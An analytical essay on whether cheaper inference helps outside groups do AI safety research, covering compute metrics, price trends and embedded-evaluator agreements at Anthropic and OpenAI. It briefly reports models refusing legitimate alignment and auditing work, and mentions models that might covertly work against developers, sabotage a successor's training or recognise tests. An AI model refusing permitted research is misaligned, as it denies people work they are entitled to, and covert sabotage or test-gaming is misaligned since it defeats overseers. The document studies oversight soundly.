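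Finnveden's scenario also depends on a company moving its hardware to alignment once it stops improving its models. An episode at OpenAI suggests this won't happen by default. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, OpenAI recorded a 59% fall in the GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models. But researchers quickly moved to other work, and increased GPU use on other models offset about 85% of the fall. A pause would free computing for alignment only if the company had decided in advance how to use it.

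### What could companies measure?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies have automated their research and what effect this has. Five of them would help show how much alignment research gets.

| Metric | What it could show | How easy to collect | How sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing by activity | Whether use is shifting to agents inside the company | Moderate to high | High |
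| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | High | Moderate |
| How researchers spend their time | How much goes on directing and checking agents | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Researchers by team, and their performance | How many people remain to do and oversee the work | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Whether agents help safety teams as much as other teams | High | Low |

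As proposed, the first metric would not show whether a company had kept a pledge such as OpenAI's. It divides computing into activities such as training, experiments, internal use of agents and service to customers, so an experiment on deception and one on making a model better at coding would both count as experiments. Companies would also have to label jobs by purpose and publish their labelling rules. Otherwise, a company could raise its safety share by relabelling security tests or product monitoring as safety work.

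The second metric is computing costs divided by all research spending, including wages. This share can change quickly. If a researcher costs $1,200 a day, OpenAI's figures put inference at about 11% of the combined cost of researcher and agents at June's median of $150, and 33% at August's $600. At $7,000, it is 85%. These percentages exclude the cost of experiments, and the share can also rise because of higher prices or wasteful use.

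The surveys are easy to run, but researchers often misjudge how much time AI saves them. Records of how they spend their time would be more reliable, though software that monitors their screens raises privacy problems. The paper also suggests testing whether human review works by randomly sampling the code and analyses that agents produce, then recording how many have defects and whether a person had reviewed them.

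OpenAI already publishes some of this information, including agent use per researcher, the kinds of task agents do and how often they succeed. Its September figures don't separate safety teams from other teams. Separating them would take little extra work and would show whether alignment researchers get as much inference as their colleagues.

Companies have good reason to keep some of the numbers private, because rivals could use a detailed breakdown of computing to learn what they are working on. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments collect the sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Those totals would protect trade secrets but would not show whether a particular company had kept its pledge. To check this, an outside auditor would need access to the company's own records and a pledge that states the share, what it is a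 share of, and which work counts.

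## Does cheaper inference narrow or widen the gap between AI companies and outside groups?

Cheaper inference should help universities, nonprofits and government institutes keep up with AI companies, because most safety work depends at least partly on money. Checking a company's pledge is an exception, because it requires access to the company's records, and cheaper inference doesn't give outside groups that access.

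The benefit of cheaper inference to an outside group depends on what limits the group's work. The group may be unable to pay for enough inference (an affordability gap) or unable to use the strongest models or inspect their internals (an access gap). The developer may also limit what the group does with a model or publishes about it (a permission gap). Lower prices directly affect only the affordability gap.

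### How fast do prices fall?

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. A 600-fold fall in six years would require prices to halve about every eight months, faster than either rate, so the overall figure probably compares expensive early models with the cheapest recent ones.

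Du's half-lives are for classes of model, and the models in each class also improve, so a buyer who needs only a fixed level of ability saves more than the half-lives suggest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for a similar score, at about a third of the total cost. Since the number of tokens fell more than eightfold, the price per token must have nearly tripled, so someone comparing only token prices would have wrongly concluded that the job had become more expensive.

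| Measure | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| List price of mid-priced models | 2020–2026 | 1.6-fold |
| List price of cheap models | 2020–2026 | 1.9-fold |
| Price per token at equal performance | April 2023 to March 2025 | more than 3.3-fold |
| Cost of a 27% score on FrontierMath | April to December 2025 | about 5-fold |
| Cost of a fixed capability, rough trend | estimated in February 2026 | 5- to 10-fold |

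*The first two rows use Du's half-lives and the others use figures from Epoch AI. All but the last are conversions to a yearly rate.*

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also estimates that the price of a fixed capability falls tenfold each year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. That is at the top of Epoch AI's range, and the firm invests in AI companies, so a fivefold fall is a safer assumption for a budget.

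Even fivefold may be too optimistic for research agents. Many cheap models learn by imitating the output of larger ones. Epoch AI warns that such models do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle in general. It also warns that models below some size may never make good agents.

### Why can a frontier-level task cost as much as before?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent training methods improve models largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs. If so, harder tasks need more tokens, including frontier-level tasks, which only the best models of the day can do. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but somebody has to pay for inference again each time a model does a task.

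Epoch AI accepts much of this but replies that the burden doesn't last. If a complex job costs $50,000 on the first AI system able to do it, the price could fall to $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Those figures assume the fastest estimated rate, a tenfold fall each year. At a fivefold fall each year, the job would cost $2,000 after two years.

Ord and Epoch AI are both right, because they describe different tasks. A fixed task gets cheaper, while the hardest task a model can do keeps getting longer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more costly models, so rising scores give a distorted picture of how much performance a dollar buys.

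Token limits in tests of agents give a rough idea of the increase. A study published in January 2026 allowed up to 5 million tokens per attempt, while UK AISI's study from the same year allowed 30 million on some software tasks. However, the tests differ, and many attempts stop well before the limit.

Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its history at every step and uses no caching, and input tokens cost $4 per million. The hardest task that models can do takes the agent 100 steps. A year later, the price per token has fallen by 90%, but the hardest task now takes 317 steps.

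| Task | Price per million tokens | Steps | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-level task today | $4.00 | 100 | 5.05 million | $20.20 |
| The same task a year later | $0.40 | 100 | 5.05 million | $2.02 |
| Frontier-level task a year later | $0.40 | 317 | 50.4 million | $20.16 |

*Input tokens only.*

The tenfold cut in token prices pays for a task only about three times as long, because the agent rereads its whole history at each step. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months or so, it will roughly triple in about seven months. The cost of frontier-level work would then rise even if token prices fell tenfold every year. Caching and summarizing old steps would reduce the increase considerably.

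The example's tenfold price cut is also optimistic. If only the newest model can do the longer task, the buyer has to pay the newest model's rate, which falls much more slowly. Claude Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than the version before it. With a cut of that size, the 317-step task would cost $161.

### Do lower prices help both sides equally?

A general price cut doesn't change the ratio between two budgets. If a company can afford ten times as many runs as a university before the cut, it can afford ten times as many afterwards. But the cut does change how much the extra runs are worth.

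Suppose that each run of an agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, that runs are independent and that a correct answer is easy to recognise. The university can pay for 100 runs and the company for 1,000, and then the price falls tenfold.

| Problem | University's chance of success | Company's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance per run, before the price cut | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% chance per run, after it | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
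| 0.1% chance per run, after it | 63% | over 99.9% |

The university catches up almost completely on the original problem, because the company has nothing left to gain from more runs. But if the problem is ten times as hard, the university is exactly as far behind as it was at the start.

Cheaper inference therefore favours outside groups when the work doesn't get harder. Checking a model for a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of conversations would cost about $3,700 at the cached estimate used above for audits. A tenfold price cut would reduce that to $370, which many students could pay. But outside groups would remain behind on problems that get harder as models improve, such as auditing a model that has become better at recognising tests.

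Cheaper inference lowers only the cost of model calls, so a group that spends most of its money on people or GPUs saves a smaller share of its budget.

### What can outside groups already do?

A modest grant could pay for much of the published work. Anthropic's April study of automated researchers cost about $18,000 in model calls and training, and a run in the August study used at most $960 of model calls. Petri and Bloom are free to download, so a small team doesn't have to build its own auditing software.

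Open-weight models narrow the access gap too, because anyone with suitable hardware can train them, examine their internal activity and keep an unchanged copy for later tests. They are also not far behind the best closed models. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, though a developer's estimate of its own model is likely to be flattering. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

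Waiting also saves money. If the cost of a fixed capability falls five- to tenfold a year, a group that stays six months behind the frontier pays between a third and a half of the original price for the same work.

Open weights also let evaluators test a model without the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the nonprofit's 2025 tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, and its tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. But a finding about DeepSeek's model may not hold for Claude or GPT, which were trained differently.

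Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2025 that safety groups should start automating their work early. People who discussed the idea with him disagreed about whether groups outside the AI companies could do this. One of them thought that progress would take frontier models and a lot of computing power, so people interested in this work might do best to join a company's safety team first.

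Another replied that grantmakers, governments and cloud providers could together supply several million dollars of computing. On this view, the main obstacle was the software around the models, which could take more than two years to build. A group that started early could connect each new model to its software on release and get a larger improvement than the model alone would bring. With good enough software, outside groups might have better automated researchers than the companies.

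The argument for preparing early has held up well. In AuditBench, a better tool helped the same small model find far more of the hidden behaviours, so software can matter as much as the model. It is much harder to argue that outside groups could overtake the companies, which also build such software, can test it on a new model months before its release, and can use anything those groups publish.

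### What can't an outside group buy?

Company researchers can use models that nobody else can. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early, half-trained version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company never sold, so an outside group could not have repeated the experiment with any budget. Company staff can also change how a model is trained and see whether its behaviour changes, while customers have access only to the finished model.

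Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this matters for safety. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise long before then, while the company is using the model internally. For example, a misaligned model might interfere with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by sending prompts to a finished model. Apollo says that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

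A lag of a few months may also represent more missed progress than it used to. In an assessment of Anthropic, METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI for research. At twice the earlier rate, a model six months behind the frontier is missing as much progress as a model a year behind used to.

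Companies can also outspend any grant. They pay cost for inference, not the customer price, and they set their own rate limits. A team of 25 that used as much inference as OpenAI's heaviest users would spend about $44 million a year at customer prices. Few outside safety groups have a total budget that large.

Safeguards can also block safety research, because a researcher's request can look just like a dangerous one. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some of those the models don't refuse. In one safety study, GPT-5.6 refused some of the auditing work. Africa mentions internal evidence from UK AISI that Claude refuses too many requests for help with alignment research. No details of that evidence are public, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is.

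If a model refuses half of a team's requests at random, the cost of each usable run doubles, and cheaper tokens can make up for that. If the model refuses every request on a subject, cheaper tokens don't help, and the team has to use an open-weight model or ask the developer for an exception. Company researchers presumably have an easier time, since their colleagues control the safeguards.

### Who pays for outsiders' inference?

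Free credits are the smallest form of help. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 per project, which would pay for about 800 audit conversations at the cached price of $1.23 each. That is enough for a student's first study but far too little for weeks of research by agents.

Grants are larger. OpenAI announced $10 million of Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, in amounts from $100,000 to $2 million. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million, while Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. At the April study's rate of $22 per agent-hour, a $100,000 grant would pay for nine agents to run continuously for about three weeks, though a researcher would still have to check their work.

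Companies sometimes give evaluators far more than a normal grant. OpenAI provided $400,000 in API credits for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, 22 times the cost of Anthropic's April study. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but has received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

Free tokens solve the affordability problem but take away some of an outside group's independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need independence, which includes not depending on the company financially or operationally. A nonprofit that can't do its work without a company's credits doesn't fully meet that standard, even if nobody pressures it.

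Besides reducing the token bill, lower prices help outside groups fund their own investigations. If the same investigation cost $40,000, METR could more easily pay for it from its own funds, but it would still need OpenAI's transcripts.

A company can give approved organisations restricted access to a model it considers too risky to sell to everyone, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. This gives security researchers a stronger model, but the company chooses who takes part and what they may use the model for. A group that wants to study something else, such as whether the model deceives its developer, may not qualify.

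### What does METR's access at Anthropic allow?

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic also uses the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

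*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions of some sensitive information. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its opening, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

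METR had the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, though METR says some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

The chair of a UK parliamentary committee then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full report or the missing information. White said the material is commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

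Anthropic's reason is serious. Publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the race between companies more dangerous. But the company under assessment also decides what counts as sensitive, and readers have to trust both its judgement and METR's.

Redactions mattered much less in an earlier exercise. From February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no company redacted anything important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The two studies addressed different questions, so the contrast doesn't show that Anthropic has become more secretive. Deeper access probably does lead to more redactions, though, because evaluators see more that is worth keeping secret.

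### What did OpenAI agree with its four assessors?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one principle is to allow time for fixes before publishing. Such a delay is common practice for software vulnerabilities and sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that a company's tests are poor, since readers need that information most urgently while the tests are still in use.

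On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
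| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within agreed limits, and a later study of monitoring is planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a broader study intended for 2027 |

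Under the agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The paper calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

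Several researchers consider the access far too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

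The critics are right that the pilot doesn't give assessors the access employees have. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. A short pilot that leads to broader access would be a reasonable start. If the terms are the same a year from now, the critics' case will be much stronger.

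### What would free tokens change?

Transluce's pilot comes close to testing this, because OpenAI pays for all the computing. Transluce accepts no payment, so it still has to cover its own staff costs, but the price of inference no longer limits what it can do.

The access gap narrows because of the agreement rather than the free tokens. Transluce can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their unedited reasoning. It can also examine many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. It must ask OpenAI for any further access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

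The permission gap remains wide. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that one of these models deceived its users, the public would not learn this from its report. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside management see them.

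Cheaper inference can close most of the gap between what companies and outside groups can afford for audits and experiments of a fixed difficulty on models that anyone can use. Outside groups will still be well behind on the hardest new tasks, because companies can spend more and start sooner. Cheaper inference also barely affects whether outside evaluators can get access to unreleased models or have the right to publish what they find in them.

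An outside group gets the most from extra tokens on released and open-weight models, where it can run any test it likes and publish all of the results. For work inside a company, a few weeks of a lawyer's time to negotiate the right to publish may be worth more than another million dollars of credits.
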